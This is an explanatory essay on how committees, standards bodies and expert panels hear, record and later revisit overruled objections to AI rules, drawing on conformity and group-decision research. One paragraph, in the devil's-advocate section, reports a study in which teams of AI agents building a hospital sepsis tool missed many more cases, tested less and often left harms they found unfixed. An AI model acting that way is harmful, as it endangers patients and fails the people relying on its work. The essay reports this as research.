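# Preserving minority objections when institutions converge on AI rules

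## What a minority objection is and how institutions lose one

A minority objection is a reasoned disagreement with a group's decision by members who did not prevail. Universities, standards bodies, expert panels and AI companies are now setting rules for AI, such as which tools students may use and how a developer must test a model before release. Many decide by consensus or something close to it, and on most questions somebody disagrees. Some of these objections are forecasts, and a few will prove correct. Whether anyone can find them by then depends on how the institution handled them when it made the decision.

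### Consensus, majority and unanimity

People use "consensus" loosely for both unanimity and a majority, but standards bodies define it more precisely. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), takes its definition from a guide that the IEC shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Consensus there is general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The group must also have tried to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments, but according to a note, consensus need not imply unanimity. Nottingham, an engineer who has long worked on web standards, has collected other official definitions. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation repeats the ISO/IEC wording almost exactly, and US government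 guidance on standards also accepts general agreement short of unanimity.

Suppose a university committee of twelve has to decide whether an AI chatbot may answer students who write to the counselling service at night. A filter is meant to pass messages from students in crisis to a person on call. Ten members want to go ahead, but a nurse and a student representative object.

If a group decides by majority rule and votes ten to two to adopt a chatbot, the tally records that two people disagreed but not why. Something similar happened in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the forty members of its new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Six months earlier, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the Assembly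 had created the panel by consensus. That decision left no tally to show who had doubts.

Under unanimity, the nurse and the student can each block the chatbot. The other ten must persuade them, change the plan or drop it. That gives two people a great deal of bargaining power and tempts everyone to cut the plan down to whatever nobody objects to.

Consensus leaves the result to somebody's judgment, usually the chair's. That person must decide whether the opposition is sustained or whether the two would give way if a counsellor read a sample of each night's messages. They must also decide whether two people are an important part of the interests concerned. By headcount they hardly are, but the student is the only member who speaks for the people who will use the service, so a chair could rule either way in good faith.

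The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose engineers write the internet's protocols, uses a variant called rough consensus, which gives headcount very little weight. An IETF draft on decision-making (2026) tells the group to judge an objection on its merits, whether one person raises it or many. The group must address the objection but need not accept it. So the ten would have to give the nurse a proper reply, but could then go ahead even if the nurse still objected.

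Some designs combine a goal of consensus with a fallback vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the UN panel existed, proposed that a council aim for consensus on the final report and fall back on a two-thirds vote. In a committee of twelve, two-thirds is eight votes, so ten members who know the fallback exists have less reason to bargain with the other two.

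If the committee hears the two and decides against them, their objection is overruled, which is ordinary and often right. Losing an objection, in the sense of losing track of it, is different and can happen under any of these rules.

### Forecasts, values and procedure

The nurse thinks the filter will miss students in crisis. The student representative thinks a person in distress deserves a human, however well the software performs. Both complain that the vendor's test results reached the committee on the morning of the vote. The three objections are a forecast, a difference of values and a complaint about procedure, and later evidence can prove only the forecast right.

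Even the forecast needs careful wording. If the nurse writes that the filter will miss more than one crisis message in twenty during its first year, readers can later check that against the year's records, which they couldn't do with "I have concerns about the filter". A correct forecast also wouldn't prove that the ten decided badly. They may have expected some misses and accepted them in order to provide a night service where there had been none, in which case the disagreement is again about values.

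A log of messages can't settle the student's objection. The others may eventually agree with the student, but they will have changed their minds about what matters rather than discovered a fact. Anyone can check the complaint about late papers by looking at the date on the email. The chatbot's later performance has no bearing on that complaint, since a rushed vote can still produce a good rule.

The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) draw a related distinction between disagreement over values, over beliefs and over preferences. They argue that a group can keep disagreeing at one level while reaching what they call meta-consensus at another. For instance, members might agree on which values are at stake but rank them differently. This distinction is hard to apply in a committee because people rarely sort their objections this way when they speak. One sentence from the nurse may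 express all three kinds of disagreement, and a minute-taker in a hurry will shorten it to "two members expressed concerns", leaving out the part that somebody could have checked.

### Five steps

The nurse's forecast can affect a later decision only if five things happen: the nurse speaks up, the committee answers, somebody writes down the objection and its reasons, the institution keeps that record where others can find it, and somebody reconsiders the decision when results come in.

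An objection goes unspoken when the nurse hears eight colleagues praise the plan and decides to say nothing. One well-known explanation is groupthink, Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drive for agreement that crowds out critical judgment.

The usual failure at the next step is that the chair politely thanks the nurse and calls the vote. A vote settles what the committee will do, but it is no reason to think the filter will work.

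The third step fails when the minutes read "the committee agreed", and a report by forty experts can fail in the same way. In July 2026 the United Nations' new panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, but the report's disclaimer presents the contents as a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A reader can tell that some members may have disagreed, but not which members or on which points. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to explain how it handles minority positions and what threshold it counts as consensus. Their request still seems fair, even though this was a first report, written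 within months of the panel's first meeting, and such a disclaimer may be what lets forty people sign at all.

Disagreement can lead an institution to omit an estimate from a report. In *Minority Reports*, the philosopher Dang (2023) describes how scientists compiling the fourth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out. Later observations were well above the published projection. Although no defined minority lost a vote, the omission had the same effect on readers, who did not learn that some of the experts expected a larger rise.

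A written objection may also be kept where nobody looks. Chan (2026), in *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education*, reviewed the websites of a hundred leading universities and warned that some course requirements may appear only in faculty senate records. If a rule in force can be that hard to find, an objection to it will be even harder to find.

A failure to reconsider is the hardest to notice. A year later, the missed messages are in the log, but the nurse has changed jobs and nobody thinks to compare the log with the old minutes. Some institutions set a reopening trigger in advance, which is a date, event or measured result that obliges them to look again. The process document of the W3C, which sets web standards, has a separate rule for reopening a decision when new information arrives.

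### Who makes AI rules, and why the rules grow alike

This matters more because institutions, to some extent, don't think the question through for themselves. If they did, an argument that failed at one might get a hearing at another.

Several kinds of institutions shape AI rules. Universities write policies for teaching and examinations. Standards bodies such as ISO, the IEC and the W3C write technical specifications, which governments may rely on. Expert panels mostly provide information, and the UN panel has no power to set rules. Companies write rules for themselves, and twelve AI developers published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what such frameworks share, including plans for oversight and periodic updates.

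The standard explanation of this kind of resemblance comes from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000) argues that once a field of organisations takes shape, its members become more alike even as each tries to change. It names three processes. Coercion comes from the law and from funders an organisation depends on. Imitation comes from uncertainty, when copying an organisation that looks successful is safer than inventing. Professional norms spread through shared training and through staff who change employers. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their cases, the New York public television station WNET. The Reagan administration had cut the station's funding, so the station had reason not to upset critics in Washington. The station also hired consultants, who recommended the same top-down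 structure they were recommending to others.

Graceva, Goerke and Breiter, in *Organisation Hochschule unter Druck* (2025), looked for the same pressures in German universities' AI policies. They sampled 88 institutions, found 29 usable policy documents and traced whom those documents linked to, cited or overlapped with. The Heidelberg University of Education, which had an early policy, scored 0.29 on a measure that rises as others refer to an institution, and the next university scored 0.11. The researchers interpreted this as imitation, the many references to a national forum on digital higher education as a sign of professional norms, and the response to laws such as the EU's AI Act as a sign of coercion.

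There is a small specimen of imitation at the UN as well. In 2024 an earlier advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), with a disclaimer claiming a "majority consensus". Its members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, as the UN AI Advisory Body put it, where "unanimous" was surely the word they wanted. The 2026 panel's disclaimer has the same phrase with the same slip. (Dignum, one of the critics of the 2026 report, sat on the 2024 body.)

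Minority objections can be lost when a university copies another's policy, because it gets the conclusions without the arguments behind them. A university that adapts Heidelberg's text will not see any disputes people there had before adopting it. Twenty-nine policies that agree may rest on far fewer than twenty-nine deliberations, and an outsider who counts them as independent judgments will trust the agreement too much.

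Similar rules are weak evidence that institutions copied each other, though. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, points out that many researchers got the theory backwards by treating similarity as the cause of ideas spreading, when it is one possible result. Institutions can also agree because they face the same facts. Every policy the German researchers analysed included a warning that no tool reliably detects AI-written text, perhaps because each university had found this for itself.

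The resemblance is also shallower than it looks. Chan found an AI task force at all hundred universities but executive-level AI leadership at only 12%. LaFrance's *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that decisions about teaching at America's flagship public universities are typically left to individual courses. That arrangement overrules fewer people, since a lecturer who dislikes the prevailing view can often write a different rule. Company frameworks differ widely too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) estimated that a firm adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

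AI itself may have the opposite effect. *Technohybridism* (2026) suggests that organisations drafting with the same few language models start from similar wording, which would strengthen all three of DiMaggio and Powell's processes. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one for policies written in a hurry.

### Whether to keep a losing objection

The simplest reason to keep an overruled forecast is that somebody can check it later. Dang adds three reasons that apply from the day of publication. A majority report on its own hides conflicting lines of evidence within the group, so readers cannot tell how firm the conclusion is. The majority also takes more care over its text when it knows a dissent will appear beside it. Dang cites the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that a strong dissent improved the majority's opinion. Finally, members who can record a disagreement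 have less reason to walk out. Moore and MacKenzie argue in *Policymaking During Crises* that open disagreement among advisers makes it harder for leaders to pass off their own judgments as expert advice.

But answering objections takes time. The IETF draft defends rough consensus partly because the work must end, and requiring unanimity would let any one objector prevent that. The W3C (2025) added a stage to the drafting of group charters, partly so that members could fix small problems before they led to formal objections. Most of this delay comes from the duty to answer objections, though, and filing the text of one the committee has already overruled adds very little.

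False balance is a more serious worry. A dissent by two members looks much like a report by ten, and Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent lowers public support for environmental policy. Industries, above all tobacco, have exploited false balance. Dang would require signatures so that readers can see who is dissenting, but concedes that minority reports may not suit a group that special interests have captured. This matters for AI because people who work for the affected companies often help write the rules.

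Committee members may also suppress objections to avoid blame. Once the nurse's warning is in the file, lawyers and journalists will treat any failure of the filter as one the committee had been warned about. This gives members a motive to keep warnings vague or out of the minutes, which would defeat the purpose of recording them. The philosopher John Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, says that expert committees may also hide their disagreements to protect their standing as experts.

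How often members would use such a right is also uncertain. The US National Institutes of Health ran expert panels from 1977 to 2013 and allowed them to issue minority reports. The panels issued more than 160 consensus reports and three minority ones. Dang takes this as a sign that dissents would not multiply. It might also mean that members who disagreed seldom thought a minority report worth the effort, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

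## Why group members withhold objections and what changes when one speaks

The right to file a minority report is no use to a member who never raises the objection. The nurse might not voice an objection to the chatbot for several reasons. The nurse may decide that the eight colleagues who praised the plan know better, and drop the doubt. The nurse may still have the doubt but think it isn't worth a quarrel. Or the nurse may know something about how students write when they are in crisis, but the committee never discusses that subject. A committee would need a different remedy for each of these, and psychologists have run experiments on all of them. Groupthink, the best-known explanation, has some of the thinnest evidence.

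### Groupthink and its tests

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in a 1971 magazine article and developed the idea in a book the following year. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, recounts that Janis started from American decisions that had gone badly, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor. Janis compared them with two that had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up as the best example of groupthink.

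Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes Janis's theory as a chain of causes. It begins with a cohesive group, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. The group must also have organisational faults, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite plan, no methodical procedure, or members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress makes things worse, especially when the threat is serious and nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's.

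Under these conditions, Janis expected eight symptoms. Members believe that they cannot fail and that their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake the resulting silence for unanimity and pressure anyone who dissents. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the group. He predicted that such a group would follow a poor decision process, considering few options, neglecting the risks of the one it prefers, making little use of experts and preparing no contingency plan.

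Janis would diagnose groupthink only if practically all of its symptoms were present, along with its causes and consequences. Few people who use the word apply that test. Dominic Cummings, once the British prime minister's chief adviser, used the word fifteen times in evidence to Parliament about the government's response to Covid-19.

In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested ten political decisions for groupthink, seven of which Janis had analyzed, in what Esser considers the most ambitious check of the historical cases. For each decision, they sorted a fixed set of statements about how a group works by how well each statement fitted a historian's account. They then compared the result with ideal patterns, including one for groupthink. The results agreed with all seven of Janis's verdicts, and the Chamberlain cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also matched groupthink. The failed attempt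 to rescue American hostages from Iran did not, so a group can avoid groupthink and still fail.

Tetlock's team also tested the causal steps in Janis's account. Organisational faults predicted a drive for agreement, which predicted the symptoms, which in turn predicted a defective process. Cohesion and stress had little to do with it. This is a problem for Janis, who thought cohesion essential, but it is useful to anyone designing a committee, because a chair can withhold a preference or invite an outsider far more easily than reduce cohesion. The evidence is second-hand, since the researchers were sorting the accounts of historians who knew how each story had ended.

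McCauley, another researcher whom Esser reviews, asked in 1989 whether the members in Janis's cases had come to agree with the majority or had only gone along with it in public. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, McCauley found that members had complied in public without agreeing in private. In four other cases, they seemed to have accepted the majority view as their own. This difference matters for preserving objections because a private ballot or a signed note might have brought out the objections of advisers who had only complied, while those who had come to agree had none left to record.

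Experiments have given groupthink theory less support. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies over that period. These studies rarely produced the whole pattern the theory predicts, and few of the experiments ended in the bad decisions that were supposed to be its hallmark. Leaders who pushed a view narrowed the discussion but did not make the decisions worse. Nobody had confirmed the full chain from causes to symptoms to defective decision-making. Esser, who reviewed much of the same evidence that year, judged the theory more favorably, mainly for the ideas it had prompted, most of which were still untested.

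Later results have given the theory of groupthink little support. Aldag, a critic of the theory since the 1990s, describes an experiment that Won-Woo Park published in 2000. Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on participants who played roles in a decision. Two results matched the predictions, and seven were significantly opposite to them. An earlier study by Moorhead and Montanari had found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more. The theory might still hold under the stress Janis had in mind, which role-players may not feel. But he meant it for groups under severe threat, often short of time, so even if it were correct, it would explain little about a university committee that meets routinely to discuss chatbots.

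The older idea of "pluralistic ignorance", which Richard Schanck wrote about in 1932, probably fits such a committee better. Each member who dislikes the favoured plan believes that nobody else does and so keeps quiet. This can happen without cohesion, a crisis or mindguards. Several of the eight colleagues who praised the chatbot may have had doubts too.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket had failed on a cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA against launching in such cold. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew it.

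The launch became a textbook case of groupthink. Esser and Lindoerfer coded statements from the official investigation as signs for or against groupthink and found twice as many for as against, with the ratio rising in the final 24 hours. Another team found all eight symptoms in the case, but Esser found only five when he reexamined it in 1995. Researchers applying the same theory to the same disaster can evidently find different symptoms, and all of them were looking for groupthink in a decision they already knew was wrong.

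The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which traces the decision back over years instead of hours. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, they studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again, and each safe return made the next instance look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, an engineer who wanted to stop the launch had to show that this flight was different from those already accepted, and the data on cold were patchy. Vaughan argued that the managers reached a disastrous decision by following the organisation's normal rules and habits, without needing any unusual group pressure.

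Vaughan's reading seems the better fit for the plainest fact about that evening, which is that the engineers did object. They gave their reasons to the people who could stop the launch and were overruled. If groupthink was the trouble, a better meeting might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, the meeting came late, because many small decisions had already moved the standard against which the managers judged the warning. (NASA's formal procedure for dissent came only after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.)

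The chatbot committee could drift in the same way. Suppose the filter misses three crisis messages in its first term and nobody comes to harm, so the committee renews the service. Next term it misses five, which is only a little worse than usual, and the committee renews again. The nurse who objects in the third year must then argue against the committee's past decisions. This could happen without anyone being pressured at any of the meetings.

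### Agreeing with a wrong majority

Some of the clearest evidence that people withhold objections comes from a simple task. In the experiment described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In each group, all but one student worked for the experimenter, and they unanimously gave a wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People who match such lines under ordinary conditions make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time on those 12 rounds, though about a quarter of them never did.

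When Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards, their explanations resembled McCauley's two kinds of agreement. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others suspected that the rest were following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. All those who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. People also sometimes describe themselves as less conformist than their peers, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*. So if a chair asks afterwards whether everyone felt free to speak, a yes is weak evidence that they did.

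The size of the majority made little difference beyond three people. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three and 31.2% with fifteen. So the nurse would feel most of the pressure of facing eleven colleagues when facing only three.

Breaking the majority's unanimity made far more difference. When one other person gave the right answer, the subjects' errors fell to a quarter of their previous level. Errors still fell to 9% when a planted dissenter chose a line that was even further from the correct one than the majority's. Asch then had the ally change sides after six rounds, and the subject's errors climbed back to about the level of someone who had never had support. Errors rose less if the ally merely left the room, supposedly to see the dean. The experiment with the defecting ally had only 27 subjects, but in the nurse's case it suggests that a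 student representative who switches to the majority before the vote may do more damage than one who misses the meeting.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated Asch's basic result at the University of Bern with 210 participants and five confederates per group. Their subjects gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Asch's figure may be high, since an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which Franzen and Mader cite, found an average of 25%.

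Everybody can see the right answer when comparing the lengths of lines, but rules on AI have no such answer. Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five political questions, after the confederates had answered. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. The questions were mild, and many of the students may never have given them much thought, so we can infer less from these results about people with long experience of an issue, such as a nurse who has worked night shifts for fifteen years.

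People who want to be right may conform more when the question is hard. In a 1996 experiment with 90 participants, Robert Baron and colleagues found that a cash prize for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small and later studies disagree about the effect of money, but the finding makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right about a hard question has a good reason to consult other people's opinions. If the others all speak first, the nurse may sincerely give up a correct forecast.

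### Facts that only one member holds

Group members can also fail to raise an objection because the evidence for it is scattered among them. In a hidden profile, members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with three people and eleven equally weighty facts, an example that applies easily to the chatbot.

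Suppose the nurse, a counsellor and an IT manager form a subcommittee. All three know four facts in the chatbot's favour from the vendor's brochure: it is cheap, it works all night, it answers at once and other universities use it. Seven facts count against it. All three know one of these, that no human reads most of the messages, and each member also knows two that the others don't. The nurse, for example, knows that students in crisis seldom use the words the filter looks for, and that many write in a language it handles badly. Each member therefore knows four facts for the chatbot and three against, and mildly favours it. If they pooled what they know, they would have seven facts against it and four for.

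Discussion should correct this, but Stasser and Titus argued that it tends not to, for two reasons. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, and people mostly mention facts that support what they already prefer. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact known to all three then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time. On average the three will hear 2.6 facts for the chatbot and 2.5 against it, so a lopsided case looks even. If they lean towards the chatbot and so mention unfavourable facts half as often, they will hear 2.6 for and 1.3 against, and will leave more confident than they arrived, although nobody has pressured anyone.

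Stasser and Titus had students read about three candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, though the group together had the complete profiles. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

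A was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups with full information and 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. In the version that steered members towards B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. When members wrote down what they remembered, the researchers found that discussion had mainly improved their memory of the winner's good points, which most members had known from the start.

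Across all the conditions in their study, 25 groups began with three members favouring one candidate and one favouring another, and the lone member's candidate never won. The seven groups that correctly chose candidate A despite scattered information all began with at least two members who preferred A.

Other researchers have reproduced the main finding many times. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years, Lu, Yuan and McLeod concluded that a group's success depends more on how much of its scattered information members share than on what proportion of the discussion they spend on it. Sharing all the information doesn't always lead to the right choice, because people judge new facts partly by whether they support the option they already prefer. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly even if members shared every fact.

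Before a meeting, a secretary can ask each member for the facts that bear on the decision and circulate the list. Everyone would then have the nurse's two facts, even if the discussion never reached them. In the experiment, by contrast, members had to hand in their reading before they met and rely on memory.

### What a spoken objection does

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and colleagues reversed Asch's design by making the confederates the minority. They showed groups of six people plainly blue slides and asked each person to name the colour. Two of the six were confederates who called the slides green. When the confederates did so every time, a small share of the real participants' answers were also green, though most participants kept saying blue. When the confederates sometimes said blue, hardly any of the participants' answers were green. A minority can therefore sway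 a majority a little, but apparently only if it is consistent.

Later work looked less at whether the minority wins and more at how it changes the majority's thinking. Moscovici argued in 1980 that people who hear a minority view begin to check the evidence for it and for their own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth went further in 1986, arguing that a minority prompts divergent thinking, in which people reconsider all the options, including some that neither side has proposed. If Nemeth is right, the nurse's objection could improve the chatbot plan even if the nurse is mistaken about the filter.

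However, more thought does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) criticized studies of dissent for mostly measuring how people thought or talked, or relying on people's later memories of a decision. Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by giving group members conflicting information, and this had not helped, but their method produced the intended disagreements only loosely. Schulz-Hardt's team instead asked each participant for a preference first, then formed groups based on those preferences.

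Groups of three chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. All 19 groups whose members had full information picked the best candidate. In the other groups, the information was split so that each member's share made the best candidate look mediocre. When all three members began by preferring the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose correctly. When they began by disagreeing but all preferred wrong candidates, 12 of 46 (26%) did. When they disagreed and one member preferred the best candidate from the start, 26 of 42 (62%) did.

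The middle result supports Nemeth's claim most directly, because nobody in those groups began with the right answer, so disagreement could help only by changing the discussion. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed. In one unanimous group, members mentioned no information and just told each other their preferences before choosing.

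The gain from 7% to 26% is only just statistically significant, so its size is uncertain. The evidence for the rise to 62% is much stronger, although the researchers could not assign supporters of the best candidate entirely at random, and those who spotted that candidate early may have been more capable. It made no difference whether a group split two against one or three ways, which suggests that a single dissenter can provide most of the benefit.

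In 16 of those 42 groups, though, the best candidate had a supporter from the start and still lost. The students wanted the right answer, could win a prize for it, had unlimited time to talk and had to agree unanimously. Even in these good conditions, a correct objection spoken aloud can fail more than a third of the time. This is the best experimental reason to keep a record of objections after the vote.

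### Appointing someone to object

Many organisations try to get the benefit of dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the plan regardless of their own view. Nemeth doubted that this would work as well as sincere dissent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with what appeared to be other participants, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of these others agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. A third either agreed as well or argued for a high payment. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere and others knew the experimenter had assigned the role, but the dissenter's arguments were word for word the same. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

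Role-played dissent seemed mostly to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then compared it with real dissent more strictly, by counting and grading the solutions people came up with. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know the advocate's view. Participants did better with a real dissenter than with any of the three advocates, including the one they knew agreed with the assigned position.

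In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says the difference arises because nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. An advocate will not be hurt, cannot be won over and has nothing to lose, so the others can treat the exchange as a formality. Using an advocate may also do harm that the experiments did not measure. A committee that has heard from its devil's advocate may feel that it has dealt with the objections and stop looking for the nurse's.

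Other evidence is more favorable to devil's advocates. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used one made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers warned that the advantage may shrink when the best answer is more deeply hidden. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite reviews in which devil's advocacy improved group decisions. These findings don't really contradict Nemeth, who compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, not with open discussion. An advocate is probably better than nothing when everyone truly agrees, but if someone already disagrees, the chair would do better to find that person.

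Objections can also be lost in teams of AI agents, because each agent treats safety as another's job. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues had Claude models build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a task on which saving money meant missing cases. With one of the models, a team of nine had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often and were less likely to fix harm they found. Having them review each other's work didn't reliably help, but appointing one as safety lead usually did, most reliably when the team also had a written safety specification. Unlike a devil's advocate, the safety lead could change anyone's code as well as voice concerns. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller on another task, and the researchers tested only Claude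 models.

### From laboratory groups to standing committees

Nearly all these experiments put students, usually strangers, together for about an hour to work on a question whose answer the researchers knew. One advantage of this setup is that Schulz-Hardt's team could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a well-informed member, which no one can do by watching a real committee. Groups also favour facts that everyone already knows largely because more people are able to mention them, and this should happen wherever people meet with different information and limited time.

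Familiarity among group members could help or hurt a group's decisions. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to name the culprit in a crime from evidence they were given. Strangers did best when everybody had the same evidence. When each member held unique clues, groups that included people who knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew while strangers tended to add up opinions. A standing committee may therefore make better use of the nurse's private knowledge than the hidden-profile experiments suggest. Whether people find it easier to disagree with friends is a separate question, which Franzen and Mader say their own study leaves open.

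Dissent is also riskier outside the laboratory. Asch's subjects could walk out and never see the majority again. The nurse will meet the same people next month and may need their votes for something else, and a junior lecturer may be disagreeing with people who will later sit on their promotion panel. The friction that devil's advocates caused within a single session could build up over years. Face-to-face discussion can also persuade people. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018), 38% of people who discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view. The study was small, with 58 participants, and its results don't show how many of the changes were improvements.

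The largest difference between Schulz-Hardt's experiment and a committee on AI rules is the kind of question they face. Schulz-Hardt's participants knew that one candidate was clearly best and that their job was to find out which. Groups may overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe that their task has a demonstrable answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this idea by telling some groups that they had enough evidence to solve a murder and others that they did not. The committee seldom believes that its question has such an answer, so the nurse's forecast about the filter may well get a better hearing if the nurse presents it as something the committee could find out rather than as one more opinion about chatbots.

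Studies of real decision-makers might fill these gaps. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, for example, applied Janis's models to the leaders of seven Fortune 500 companies. But as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, research of this kind relies on judgments made afterwards, and people who know that a decision failed may remember or describe less dissent than there was. A committee could easily avoid this problem by having members write down their views, with reasons, before the discussion starts. If the nurse wrote down a doubt beforehand and the minutes record general agreement, somebody can at least ask what happened in between.

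## How standards bodies decide that an objection has been answered

When someone objects, the committee must reply, and somebody must judge whether the reply is good enough. Standards bodies have detailed rules for this because their members are often competitors, and a firm can lose money when it loses a technical argument. ISO and the IEC ultimately count national votes, the IETF refuses to count votes, and the W3C convenes a council when a dispute cannot be settled.

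### ISO and the IEC

The members of ISO and the IEC are national bodies, so a firm or university usually has to raise an objection through its country's delegation or an expert whom that delegation nominates. National bodies that participate actively in a committee are called its P-members.

The *ISO/IEC Directives*, the rulebook ISO and IEC share, use the definition of consensus given earlier, which requires the absence of sustained opposition (ISO/IEC, 2026). To count as sustained, opposition must have been voiced at a minuted meeting, be maintained by an important part of the interests concerned, and be incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned.

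If the opposition fails this test, the leaders record it and carry on. If it passes, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may still carry on if they cannot, because sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". This does not fit well with the definition. In practice, an important interest that objects is guaranteed a hearing and an entry in the minutes, but the chair can then find consensus without its agreement.

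While the committee is still drafting, national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment on a draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. If the chair doubts whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle it.

Sustained opposition no longer matters in the formal ballots that come next. All national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. Suppose 24 P-members are the only voters and they split 17 to 7. The draft clears two-thirds with 71% but fails because 29% of the votes are against. If two of the seven gave no technical reasons, the count becomes 17 to 5, the share against drops to 23%, and the draft passes.

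A national body cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes to the draft. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it must vote no and explain why. When its reasons are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary has two weeks to contact the national body. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the technical management board, which oversees all the committees. Under such a rule, the nurse's vote against the chatbot would count because a filter's error rate is a technical matter, but the student's belief that a person in distress deserves a human might not.

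Within twelve weeks of the ballot, the committee's secretariat must send the national bodies a report with the result, the text of every comment and its own observation on each. A draft that has passed and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. European standards bodies took a similar shortcut in 2025 for some overdue AI standards. Any other draft usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds, after which nobody may make technical changes. The secretary marks any comments from that vote "noted for future consideration" and keeps them for the standard's next periodic review.

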